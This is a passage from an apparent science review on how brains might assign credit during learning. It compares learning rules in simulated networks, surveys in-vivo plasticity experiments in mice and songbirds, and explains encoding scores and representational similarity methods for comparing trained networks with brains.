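To test whether errors could reach distant areas, the researchers trained networks of increasing depth to copy randomly initialised networks with the same layout. Their model matched backpropagation at every depth. Sacramento's model and another with dendritic errors did worse when errors had to cross more than two areas, because small mistakes in the inhibition corrupted the error signal at each stage. The deepest test, with five areas, is weak evidence about the effect of depth, because even backpropagation cut the loss only about tenfold there, and training just the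 last three areas did equally well.

Max and colleagues found that giving the representation cells different response curves hardly affected learning, but small variations in the error cells disrupted it, mainly because they could reverse the sign of an error. A brain that learned this way would therefore need unusually precise error cells.

Two of the old objections are also only partly answered. Max and colleagues set the feedback weights to noisy copies of the forward weights and relied on earlier work to show that a brain could learn them. The error cells can also have negative outputs, which real cells can't. Max and colleagues suggest separate populations of cells for positive and negative errors but did not include these in the simulations.

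### A network that organises its own feedback

All these models start with some of their learning machinery built in. MIT researchers argue in a PNAS paper published on 9 October 2026 that models should not start this way, because nobody designs the brain's learning circuits. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, reports their view that a model should be judged by how far it can organise itself, including the parts that adjust its connections.

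A manuscript from February by the same lead authors gives the details of such a network. In Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*, one stream of units carries activity up from the input, and another carries errors down from the output. Connections run within each stream and between them in both directions. All four kinds start with random weights and learn by local rules. For the forward weights, the rule is

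change in weight = learning rate × (error-stream activity × input activity − decay × weight)

The streams can have different widths, so the network needs no one-to-one pairs of cells.

The table shows its accuracy on three sets of images, with the averages of five runs.

| Learning rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.4% | 50.4% | 41.0% |
| Feedback alignment | 97.8% | 47.9% | 39.3% |
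| Kolen-Pollack | 98.5% | 48.2% | 40.3% |
| Self-organising network | 98.9% | 51.9% | 41.5% |

The new network outperformed backpropagation by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, but accuracy was around 50%. The networks had only fully connected layers, which suit photographs badly, whereas the image-recognition networks described earlier reached about 90% with standard training. The gain therefore doesn't show that the rule could replace backpropagation where backpropagation works well. The manuscript also reports about 97% for ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures on which fully connected networks usually reach about 90%, so its absolute figures need independent checking.

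The experiments that disabled parts of the rule are more informative. When only the forward weights could learn, the network did little better than a linear one. The largest single improvement came from also letting the connections from the error stream to the forward stream learn. Replacing each cell's error with one number shared across the layer made learning much worse, which supports the old claim that each cell needs its own error.

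Liao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the forward updates equal those of gradient descent multiplied by a matrix that can stretch or shrink them but cannot turn them against the gradient. One condition is that the error stream already carries a stable linear transformation of the true error. Producing such a signal is much of what a learning circuit has to achieve, so the proof does more to explain why the network works once organised than how it organises itself. People also still chose the layers, the two streams and the rules.

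### Larger tasks

Most of these results come from digits, toy problems and small photographs. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov and colleagues (2018) tested backpropagation, feedback alignment and target propagation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All three had done well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, in networks of the same type, backpropagation classified about 29% of the images correctly, feedback alignment about 7% and target propagation less than 2%.

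The performance gap with backpropagation nearly closes if the feedback weights learn to match the forward ones. Akrout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, trained much better ImageNet networks using the Kolen-Pollack scheme and a noise-based alternative, and came within about one percentage point of backpropagation. Weight transport is therefore probably not the main obstacle to learning at scale, if the brain has some way to align its feedback. However, those networks still separated the forward and backward passes and allowed negative errors.

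Predictive coding has improved more recently. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti et al., 2024) found that it matched backpropagation in small image networks but fell behind in deeper ones. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) then scaled the weights so that predictive coding could train networks with more than 100 layers, although on simple classification tasks.

Methods based on noise can even adjust large language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi and colleagues (2023) perturbed the weights of models with up to 66 billion parameters and often got results close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. But those models had already been trained with backpropagation, and making small adjustments to a trained model is much easier than training one from random weights. Max and colleagues still describe backpropagation as the only practical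 method for training networks from the beginning on complex tasks.

The brain could still use a learning rule that performs poorly on ImageNet, because brains have different architectures and no animal learns by classifying a million labelled photographs. But poor performance weakens the argument that the brain must use a particular rule because it is powerful enough, since most of these rules have not been shown to be that powerful.

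### Could use it, or does use it?

A successful simulation shows that a circuit with certain properties could learn a task by a certain rule, but not that brains have that circuit or use that rule. Very different rules reach similar accuracy in simulations, so accuracy alone can't identify the rule, in a simulation or in an animal. In the model of Max and colleagues, for example, some networks learned well even when their weight changes were at angles of up to 90° to those of backpropagation.

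A model is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody built into it. One example is a model of the cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learning which actions lead to reward. According to Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning*, researchers at Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook built it from small circuits of simulated cells. It also included a brainstem and a group of cells that release acetylcholine, which made the model's choices variable at first. As learning strengthened connections in the cortex and striatum, these two regions suppressed the variability.

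The model learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories with the same uneven progress as macaques on the same task, although the researchers had not fitted it to the monkeys' data. Unexpectedly, the activity of about 20% of its cells predicted wrong answers. The team at first took these "incongruent" neurons for a quirk of the model, but MIT News reports that they then found the same kind of cell, previously unnoticed, in recordings they already had from the animals. Earl Miller, one of the researchers, suggests that such cells help an animal try alternatives in case the rules change.

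This is better evidence than a matching learning curve because the cells were unexpected. It supports the model's general organisation more than its exact rule for changing synapses, since other circuits in which two choices compete might also contain cells that favour the wrong choice. The proposed purpose of the cells is a guess that the recordings do not test.

The learning rules above make the same kind of predictions. Max and colleagues expect noise added to the upper layers of the cortex, where they place the error cells, to harm learning more than the same amount added to the deeper layers. Liao and colleagues predict that connections in both directions between the two streams change during learning, which feedback alignment does not require. Rules that rely on a single broadcast signal, such as node perturbation, would send every cell the same signal, but MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences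 reports teaching signals in mice that differ from one neuron to another. This finding counts against broadcast signals as the whole explanation, but it fits several of the other rules equally well.

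## Experiments in living animals: how synapses change during learning

To find out whether a brain uses any of the simulated rules, researchers have to study animals as they learn, which is difficult. Most knowledge of how neurons change comes from slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish, as Regele-Blasco and Palmer (2024) point out in *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*. In a slice, researchers control the stimulation and there is no behaviour to learn.

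Researchers watch synapses in a living brain mainly with two-photon microscopes, which can image fluorescent cells below the surface of the cortex. They can image the same stretch of dendrite repeatedly over weeks. Most excitatory synapses on a pyramidal cell sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrites, and a larger spine usually means a stronger synapse. Fluorescent sensors can also record activity, but only indirectly. For example, the sensor used in *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* lights up when a synapse receives glutamate, but does not directly measure the synapse's strength.

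### Two rules in one cell

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed single synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a motor task. They studied pyramidal cells in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, and compared synapses on each cell's apical dendrites with those on its basal dendrites, the shorter branches around the cell body.

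Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they had been active when the cell spiked, which is roughly Hebb's rule. For apical synapses, the best predictor of strengthening was being active at the same time as nearby synapses on the dendrite. When the researchers stopped the cells from firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but the change in apical synapses was unaffected.

This intervention is good evidence that one cell uses at least two rules, and that only one of them needs the cell's spikes. The evidence about neighbouring synapses is weaker because it is correlational. Nearby synapses may receive related inputs, so their shared activity could accompany the strengthening without causing it. A causal role is still plausible, because a dendritic spike triggered by neighbouring synapses would let calcium into the branch even if the cell body stayed silent.

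Both rules are local, and neither includes any measure of how well the mouse performed. They could help with credit assignment if the apical dendrites receive information about performance from elsewhere, but the experiment did not test this. It is therefore too strong to say, as Komiyama does in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, that the discovery fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment.

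Other experiments show that parts of a cell can change separately. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the sound produced larger responses in the tuft (the outermost branches of the apical dendrite) of cells in the auditory cortex, but not in their basal dendrites. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity during associative learning* (2022) reports that fear learning changed dendrites and cell bodies differently in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and that inhibition of particular parts of the cell regulated this difference.

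Mere exposure to a stimulus may not be enough to change the tuft. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, mice learned to tell apart two directions in which an experimenter moved their whiskers. Tufts in the touch area of the cortex became more selective for direction, but repeated stimulation without the task did not have this effect. A purely Hebbian rule does not easily explain the difference, because the stimulus was present in both cases. Nor does a simple rule that strengthens whatever comes before a reward easily explain the result, because selectivity improved equally for both directions and only one led to a reward.

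### A place field from a single event

Synapses can change much faster in CA1, part of the hippocampus. Many cells there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. A silent cell can acquire a place field in one pass through the spot, by a process called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP).

Suppose a mouse is running along a track. A CA1 cell in the hippocampus receives input from CA3, a neighbouring region whose cells are active at different places, but this input is too weak to make the CA1 cell fire. Then input from the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus to the rest of the cortex, triggers a plateau potential in the cell's apical dendrite, a large, long electrical event that spreads through the cell. CA3 synapses that were active in the seconds before or after the plateau become stronger. When the mouse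 next approaches the same spot, those synapses gradually raise the cell's voltage, and the cell fires.

Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP) provides content*, summarise how the change in a synapse's strength depends on timing and on its earlier strength. The data vary a lot from trial to trial, so the table gives only the average pattern.

| When input arrives, relative to the start of the plateau | Weak synapse | Strong synapse |
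|---|---|---|
| 6 to 3 seconds before | Little change | Weakens |
| 3 seconds before to 2 seconds after | Strengthens | Little change |
| 2 to 4 seconds after | Little change | Weakens |

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity works over tens of milliseconds and typically takes dozens of pairings. BTSP needs one or a few events and does not depend on whether the CA1 cell fires. BTSP's long window also affects the size of the place field, and experiments have found that faster running produces wider fields. A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers 1 metre during the five seconds in which weak synapses can strengthen, and 2 metres at 40 centimetres per second.

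At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes 18 steps to raise the output of the first section's two-weight chain from 0.2 to above 0.9. BTSP instead makes a large change at once, and its rule has no term for the difference between the cell's output and a target.

Whether BTSP can assign credit depends on what triggers the plateau. Wu and Maass treat plateaus as largely random. In their simplified model, each synapse is either on or off, and a synapse receiving input switches with a probability of one half if its cell has a plateau. A network of these cells can store a pattern after one presentation and recall it from a fragment. The network works well when about one cell in 200 has a plateau for each pattern, which is close to the rate found in experiments. However, random plateaus cannot correct mistakes. If the entorhinal cortex instead triggers plateaus when something important happens,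 the plateaus could act as a teaching signal.

### Odours, sticky tape and one-shot learning

BTSP can also make cells respond to things other than places, such as odours. In *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the hippocampus creates non-spatial representations during learning*, Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues (2025) recorded CA1 cells in mice that smelled two odours five seconds apart. The mice had to lick a spout if the odours differed. Some cells had a single, very large calcium event and then responded to the same odour on later trials. The researchers call these events "plateau-like" because they measured calcium, not voltage.

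Most large events had no such effect. Even during the second half of the odour, when success was most likely, only 15% created a lasting response, compared with at most 0.6% of small events. To test whether large events cause these responses, the researchers used light to stimulate single cells for one second. A single stimulation sometimes created an odour response, about as often as natural events did.

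They then inhibited two parts of the entorhinal cortex in trained mice. Inhibiting the medial part reduced the number of plateau-like events from 1.91 to 1.60 per cell per day. Inhibiting the lateral part, which carries more information about odours, reduced the events' success rate from 7.2% to 3.2%. The medial part therefore seems to help trigger the events, and the lateral part seems to supply what the cell learns.

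Neither kind of inhibition affected the mice's performance, but these mice already knew the task, so BTSP could still be needed to learn it. Large events were most likely to create odour responses on the first day the mice encountered the odours, when they were still performing at chance. That timing suggests a role in early learning, but the experiment links the events only to the cells' responses, not to what the mice learned.

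Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct link to behaviour in *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*. They left a piece of tape, sticky side up, in an arena with a mouse. The mouse soon touched the tape and had to pull it off. At least a day later, they put the mouse back with a new piece of tape. The share of mice that touched it within 15 seconds had fallen from 71% to 29%, and mice still avoided the tape after a month. Non-sticky tape had no such effect.

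The researchers also measured the connection from the cortex to the striatum by stimulating the cortical fibres with light before and after the experience. They report that a day later the response had grown in 10 of the 13 mice that had touched the tape for 20 seconds or less, but in only one of the 10 that had touched it for longer. The mice with longer contact could still learn to avoid the tape, presumably through another mechanism or another part of the brain.

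The strengthening after brief contact seems to depend on endocannabinoids, signalling molecules that act on the same receptors as cannabis. Disrupting this pathway in the striatum, genetically or with a drug, impaired learning from the single encounter. The mechanism is a form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity that requires only a few spikes, so one-shot learning does not always depend on a window of several seconds.

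### Opposite signals for opposite neurons

None of these experiments shows how a cell could receive a signal indicating whether it should become more or less active. To look for such a signal, researchers need to know what each cell contributes to a task, which they don't in ordinary behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by designing a task in which they chose each cell's contribution. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

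In each of six mice, the researchers selected eight or ten pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups. The mouse saw a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the first group, called P+, turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the second group, P−, turned it away. If the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds, the mouse received sugar water. The researchers set the threshold for this reward so that the mouse's ordinary neural activity would reach it about half the time.

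The mice improved over two weeks of training. According to the preprint, the P+ cells mostly kept their earlier level of activity while the P− cells became less active, though MIT describes the mice as learning to switch on the right neurons. The two groups of cells were intermingled and equally active at first, so the mice could not have succeeded by raising or lowering the activity of the whole area.

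The researchers imaged each cell's apical dendrite at two heights, one near the cell body and the other just below the tuft. The two places were nearly always active together, so the useful information was in the size of the events. For each cell, they fitted a straight line that predicted the size of the event just below the tuft from the size of the event near the cell body. If the line predicts a size of 8 and the actual size is 11, the difference of +3 means that the dendrite amplified the event, while a negative difference means that the dendrite weakened it.

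They used these differences to test whether the dendrites carried information that the cell bodies did not. In each case below, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What a classifier had to predict | Information it used | Accuracy in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a dendrite would amplify an event | Activity of surrounding cells in the previous 2 seconds | 61% |
| Whether the mouse had just succeeded | Dendritic differences in the next 2 seconds | 63% |
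| Whether the trial was about to succeed | Dendritic differences in the last 2 seconds | 57% |

The first figure is favourable because it covers only the roughly 20% of 466 cells in which the size of the difference was predictable. All three accuracies are modest. The dendrites carried some information about the task, but much of their activity remained unexplained.

In the main test, P+ dendrites amplified events relatively more when the pattern was moving towards the target, and P− dendrites did so when it was moving away. This difference appeared in all six mice. If all the cells had received the same broadcast signal, dendrites in both groups should have amplified events at the same times.

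Part of this result could come from the task. Greater activity in P+ cells moves the pattern towards the target, so any input that excites those cells tends to coincide with progress. The researchers reduced this problem by removing the part of the dendritic signal that the cell body's activity predicted. They also repeated the analysis with cells whose cell bodies were equally active during progress and setbacks, and the opposite responses remained.

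### What the dendritic signals might do

In a second set of mice, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress activity in apical dendrites. These cells are in layer 1, the top layer of the cortex. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn. The researchers recalibrated the task with the light on, so a general drop in activity should not have made the task impossible. But the light also suppressed other activity in the apical dendrites. The result shows that learning this task depends on the suppressed activity, but not that it depends on the opposite signals in particular.

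The dendritic signals in the mice also differed from the errors in standard backpropagation, because they tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking. If a pattern is 30° from its target, by contrast, the output error in backpropagation is the same whether the pattern was 60° or 15° away a moment earlier.

The experiment did not measure synapses, so the signals may help the cells control the pattern from moment to moment instead of changing their synapses. Francioni and colleagues leave this question open. They also do not know where the signals come from. Other cortical areas could send them, or they could result from dopamine or local connections. A dendrite might also produce a cell-specific signal by combining a progress signal broadcast to many cells with its own cell's recent activity, although the comparison of equally active cell bodies makes this less likely.

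Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action, correction*, give a reason to take the alternative seriously. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a sound, then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left spout partly blocked the tongue's old path to the right one. On trials that called for the right spout, the median error rate rose from 6% to 42%, and the mice gradually learned a new movement.

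In the frontal cortex, activity in the cell bodies of layer 5 followed both the sounds and the movement, while activity in the tufts mainly followed the sounds. When a mouse made a movement error, additional tuft activity appeared selectively if the mouse then corrected itself. A pure error signal should appear after every error, so this activity could instead help produce the correction or reflect the animal noticing the mistake.

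The responses of tufts and cell bodies also changed in opposite directions during learning, so a model that gives each cell a single overall response would miss part of the change. But the researchers imaged tufts and cell bodies on alternate days, so they compared populations rather than the two parts of one cell at the same moment. They also studied a different brain area and task from Francioni and colleagues, and their results limit how far anyone should generalise from the retrosplenial cortex.

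### Where the connections change

When a mouse learns to control one cell, the synapses that change could be near that cell or in a distant area that sends it input. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, a preprint by Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), mice moved a spout towards themselves by activating a single cell in the motor cortex. The researchers picked a new cell each day. After 40 trials, the chosen cell's average response had more than doubled, a larger change than in most of the several hundred cells around it.

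To map connections, the researchers used light to activate groups of ten cells and recorded how the others responded. They did this at the end of each day and compared the maps from consecutive days. They also used backpropagation to train two kinds of simulated network, one that could change only the connections within the motor cortex and one that could change only the connections coming into it.

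Both networks learned the task, so learning alone could not show where the change had happened, but the two networks predicted different maps. If local connections change, cells whose activity becomes more closely related during learning should also come to influence each other more strongly. This relation was absent in the network where only the inputs changed. It was present in the mice, which supports local change.

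Changes in related activity were only very weakly correlated with changes in connections. The correlation was 0.06 across about 82,000 combinations of a cell and a stimulated group, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in connection changes. Noise in the maps may explain much of this weakness, and neural activity also drifts between days without any new task. The stimulated cells can influence others through intermediate cells, so a change on the map is not necessarily a change at one synapse. The experiment helps to show where learning occurs, but it provides little evidence about the learning rule. The researchers used backpropagation to train their models, not as a theory of how the mice learned.

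### The wiring of a songbird

Node perturbation, a rule for learning from random noise and a shared success signal, makes a prediction about anatomy when applied to birdsong. A young zebra finch varies its song and gradually keeps the variations that sound better. Fee and Goldberg's model places this learning in Area X, part of the bird's basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum. The rule's three terms correspond to three inputs.

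| Term in node perturbation | Proposed input to Area X |
|---|---|
| Activity of the input | Fibres from HVC, a region that marks each moment in the song |
| Noise in the unit | Fibres from LMAN, a region that makes the song vary |
| Change in loss, with its sign reversed | Dopamine, which reports whether the song was better than expected |

If a variation follows a timing signal by about 15 milliseconds, the timing synapse keeps a temporary chemical trace of the pairing. If dopamine arrives soon afterwards, it strengthens the synapses that have this trace. The bird is then more likely to repeat the successful variation the next time it reaches that moment in the song.

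Each timing synapse needs its own trace, so it should sit on a spine, which keeps the synapse's chemical signals separate from its neighbours'. Information about the variation has to reach many timing synapses at once, so the fibres that carry it should connect to the shaft of the dendrite. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions by reconstructing the wiring of Area X from electron microscope images of two adult finches.

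In the larger sample, 79% of the contact area from timing fibres was on spines, compared with 47% for the fibres that carry variation. In the second bird, the figures were 87% and 45%. The researchers then simulated a cell with its real shape. Learning needed only one synapse from a variation fibre if it was on the shaft, but at least four if they were on spines.

The prediction came before the data, which makes the match more convincing. But nearly half of the input from the variation fibres was on spines, which the simple version of the model does not predict. Kornfeld and colleagues suggest that these synapses may carry information to the cell about which sounds came earlier. Both birds were adults, and the electron microscope shows only dead tissue, so nobody saw a synapse change. The wiring would suit node perturbation, but it might also suit other rules in which one input controls whether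 another can change.

### New synapses, lost synapses and altered excitability

All the rules above adjust the strength of existing synapses, but the brain also gains and loses synapses. Regele-Blasco and Palmer review evidence that spines appear and disappear with experience. According to the review *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*, a third of the new spines that form early in learning appear in clusters, usually as neighbouring pairs. These pairs might help trigger the dendritic spikes described earlier, so a new synapse's location may matter as well as its strength.

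In an artificial network, adding a connection is the same as changing a weight from zero to another value, and removing one is the same as setting its weight to zero, so gaining or losing a synapse can be described as a weight change. But an ordinary artificial network starts training with every connection it will ever have, and gradient descent can adjust any of them. In a brain, a new synapse can form only where two cells come close enough, and the learning rules in the previous section do not specify which connections should form.

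The balance between gain and loss also changes with age. In *Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found that spines seemed to disappear faster in mice over 20 months old than in younger adults, which contributed to a lower total.

Inhibitory synapses change too. In *Learning-induced remodelling of inhibitory synapses in the motor cortex*, Bhembre, Paolino and colleagues (2024) trained mice for one day to stay on a rotating rod that gradually sped up. Afterwards, clusters of a protein that marks inhibitory synapses were larger in cells of the motor cortex. In *All-optical voltage interrogation for probing synaptic plasticity in vivo*, researchers worked with awake mice and paired two inputs to cells in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. The pairing caused a lasting change in the cells'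 inhibitory responses. This method tests a rule for synaptic change more directly than watching synapses change during a task.

A cell can also change how it responds to the same synaptic input. Regele-Blasco and Palmer describe changes that make a whole cell or one of its branches easier to excite, including changes in the number and position of ion channels. If a branch needs a lower voltage to produce a dendritic spike, the same synapses can make the cell fire more often.

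A change in the excitability of a whole cell resembles a change in an artificial unit's bias. A change in the excitability of one branch is harder to match, because a standard artificial unit has no branches and its non-linear function stays fixed. Branch changes also complicate the view of Beniaguev and colleagues that plasticity changes only the first layer of the deep network equivalent to a cell. If branches become easier to excite, the deeper layers of that network change as well.

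Describing learning only as changes in synaptic strength leaves out some other lasting changes in the brain, even if synaptic strength turns out to matter most. It is unclear how much each kind of change contributes to learning. In living animals the changes tend to occur together, and researchers usually study them one at a time.

### Which learning rules remain possible

Several of these experiments make particular learning rules less plausible, at least in the brain areas and tasks studied, but none identifies the rule the brain uses.

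| Candidate rule | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Hebb's rule or spike timing at every synapse | Basal synapses fit. Apical synapses can strengthen without the cell's spikes, and BTSP in CA1 does not need them either. |
| One broadcast signal for all cells | The opposite signals in retrosplenial dendrites count against this in the cortex. Songbird wiring supports a version of it in the basal ganglia. |
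| Standard backpropagation | Cell-specific signals fit, but they follow the change in error instead of the error. |
| Difference target propagation | Francioni and colleagues consider it compatible with their data, though they did not test it against other rules. |
| Errors in apical dendrites | Cell-specific signals and the failure to learn without dendritic activity both fit. Activity tied to corrections suggests that the dendrites have other jobs too. |

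In the Kolen-Pollack scheme for how feedback connections might learn, a forward synapse and its feedback partner receive the same change, which depends partly on the activity of the lower cell. The feedback synapse sits on that lower cell, so stopping the cell from firing should stop both synapses from learning. But Wright and colleagues found that apical synapses still strengthened when their cell could not fire. This is a problem for the simplest version of the scheme if those synapses carry feedback from higher areas and the lower cell signals its activity by spikes.

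These experiments leave predictive coding and prospective configuration largely untested. Prospective configuration predicts that firing changes before synapses do. Researchers would have to record firing and synaptic changes in the same cells, with precise timing, to check this.

The evidence for theories that place error signals in dendrites has the same gap. Wright and colleagues measured changes at synapses, and Francioni and colleagues measured a possible teaching signal, but neither study measured both. A stronger test would be to record the signal in a cell's apical dendrite, use it to predict which of the cell's basal synapses will strengthen or weaken, and then reverse the signal to see whether the changes also reverse.

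## Comparisons of activity in trained networks and in brains

Researchers also show the same pictures to a brain and to a trained network and compare the responses. Since 2014 they have repeatedly found similarities. Different learning processes can produce similar activity, so these similarities alone don't show that networks and brains also learn in similar ways, though some people take them as a sign of this.

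### Encoding scores

An encoding score measures how well a network's activations predict a brain's responses. Researchers fit a linear formula from the activations to the responses for some pictures, then use it to predict the responses to other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

Suppose one unit has activations of 1, 2 and 3 for three pictures, and a neuron responds to the same pictures with 3, 5 and 7 spikes. The best formula for predicting the neuron's response is 1 + 2 × activation. If three new pictures give activations of 0, 2 and 4, the predicted responses are 1, 5 and 9 spikes. If the neuron actually fires 2, 3 and 7 spikes, the encoding score, which is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, is 0.94. Many studies report the square of the correlation, here 0.89, as the share of variance explained.

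A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, enough to fit almost any set of responses to a few hundred pictures. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and they score predictions only for pictures not used in the fitting.

Neurons also respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, which limits how well any formula can predict their responses. To allow for this, *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) divides the raw correlation by a measure of how repeatable the responses are. If the raw correlation is 0.5 and this measure is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.625, and the share of variance explained rises from 25% to 39%. A model that explains half of the "explainable" variance may therefore explain much less than half of the total variance in a neuron's responses.

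Encoding scores let researchers rank networks. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes Brain-Score, a public platform that averages these scores with measures of behaviour and the timing of neural responses.

### Representational similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without fitting a formula. Researchers measure how much the network's activity differs between the pictures in each pair, do the same for the brain, and compare the two lists of differences. The number of units in the network can differ from the number of neurons in the brain.

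For example, suppose two network units have activations of (1, 1) for a cat, (2, 1) for a dog and (5, 4) for a car. Suppose also that three neurons respond to the same pictures, in the same order, with (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 2).

| Pair of pictures | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cat and car | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog and car | 4.2 | 3.7 |

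In both systems the cat and the dog are the closest pair, but the other two pairs are in the opposite order. The usual score is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 0.5 here. With 720 pictures, there are 258,840 pairs to rank.

### Networks that predict the visual cortex

In monkeys and people, visual information passes through a series of cortical areas. The first, V1, responds mainly to edges. V4 comes later, and the last, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), responds to whole objects.

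Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded responses at 168 sites in macaque IT to 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories. They then ran thousands of candidate networks on the same pictures. The networks that sorted the objects better also tended to predict the IT responses better. The researchers designed their best network without brain data. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best comparison model, and its middle layers predicted responses in V4.

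A hypothetical model given the category of every picture predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex significantly less well than the network did. The network's match to IT therefore can't be due only to the network and the monkeys separating the same eight categories.

Yamins and colleagues drew the weights of their candidate networks at random within certain ranges and searched over 57 settings, such as the number of layers, the thresholds and the ranges themselves. They built the best network by combining several networks chosen for their performance. People often cite this study as evidence that training makes networks brain-like, even though gradient descent did not set the candidate networks' weights. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) did include networks trained by backpropagation, and the best of them represented objects about as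 well as IT did.

### What an untrained network controls for

A trained network may resemble a brain because of what it learned or because of its architecture. Image networks usually apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and each layer combines information from a larger area than the previous layer did. The visual cortex is organized in a roughly similar way. Testing an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of the resemblance comes from the architecture. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) says every study that compares trained networks with brains should include an untrained network.

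In higher visual areas, these controls suggest that training matters. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared nine architectures with human IT and found that the trained versions matched it better than the untrained ones. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) looked at which layer best predicted each area. For most trained networks, V4 matched a higher layer than V1 did, consistent with their order in the brain. For the untrained network and for networks trained to find edges or vanishing points, both areas matched the same layer. So the architecture alone did not produce the right order, and only some kinds of training did.

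### A drop that depended on the analysis

The evidence is less clear for V1. Several studies had reported that untrained networks match V1 as well as trained ones, or better. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) tracked this effect during training. The brain data came from three people who viewed 720 pictures of objects during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Leutenegger compared their responses with those of small image networks at eight checkpoints over 40 passes through the training data.

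In the version released in May, the similarity between V1 and the network trained by backpropagation fell from 0.102 to 0.011 after a single pass. Similarity to the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects, rose from −0.001 to 0.011 over the full training. Leutenegger described this rise as only suggestive and did not test its significance.

Later work has not supported the drop in V1 similarity. In August, Leutenegger reported a software error that had affected two of the four learning rules in the study, and withdrew the claim that local rules preserve similarity to V1 better than backpropagation does. The networks had also learned from pictures 32 pixels wide, while the comparison with the brain used pictures 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the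 untrained network led in V1 similarity by 0.030 at 224 pixels but had no lead at 32.

In November 2026, Leutenegger reported in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* that even the lead at 224 pixels depended on how the data were prepared. These studies usually measure the distance between two response patterns as 1 minus their correlation. Suppose three voxels respond to one picture with (11, 0, 4) and to another with (9, 0, 6). The correlation is 0.94, so the distance is 0.06. But most of this similarity comes from the voxels' average responses, (10, 0, 5), which have nothing to do with the difference between the pictures. Subtracting these averages leaves (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which are opposites, so the distance becomes 2, the largest possible.

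Subtracting the average responses from the brain data cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 ways of analysing the data, five put the untrained network clearly ahead, nine put the trained network clearly ahead, and the rest were inconclusive. In a second dataset, collected from eight people and prepared in the usual way, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

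The trained network had higher encoding scores than the untrained network in both datasets. In the first, when the analysis divided the picture into 16 regions, the trained network's median correlation with V1 was 0.086, about twice the untrained network's. But using only the brightness and contrast of each region gave a higher correlation, 0.106, so neither network was a good model of V1 in this test.

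Training's small advantage was more consistent in LOC. The trained network scored higher in every analysis of the first dataset, but the difference was statistically clear in only about half of them. Six larger networks did not show a consistent advantage. These results don't establish that training makes a network less like V1, and they are only weak evidence that it makes a network more like LOC.

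### Looking for gradients in the brain

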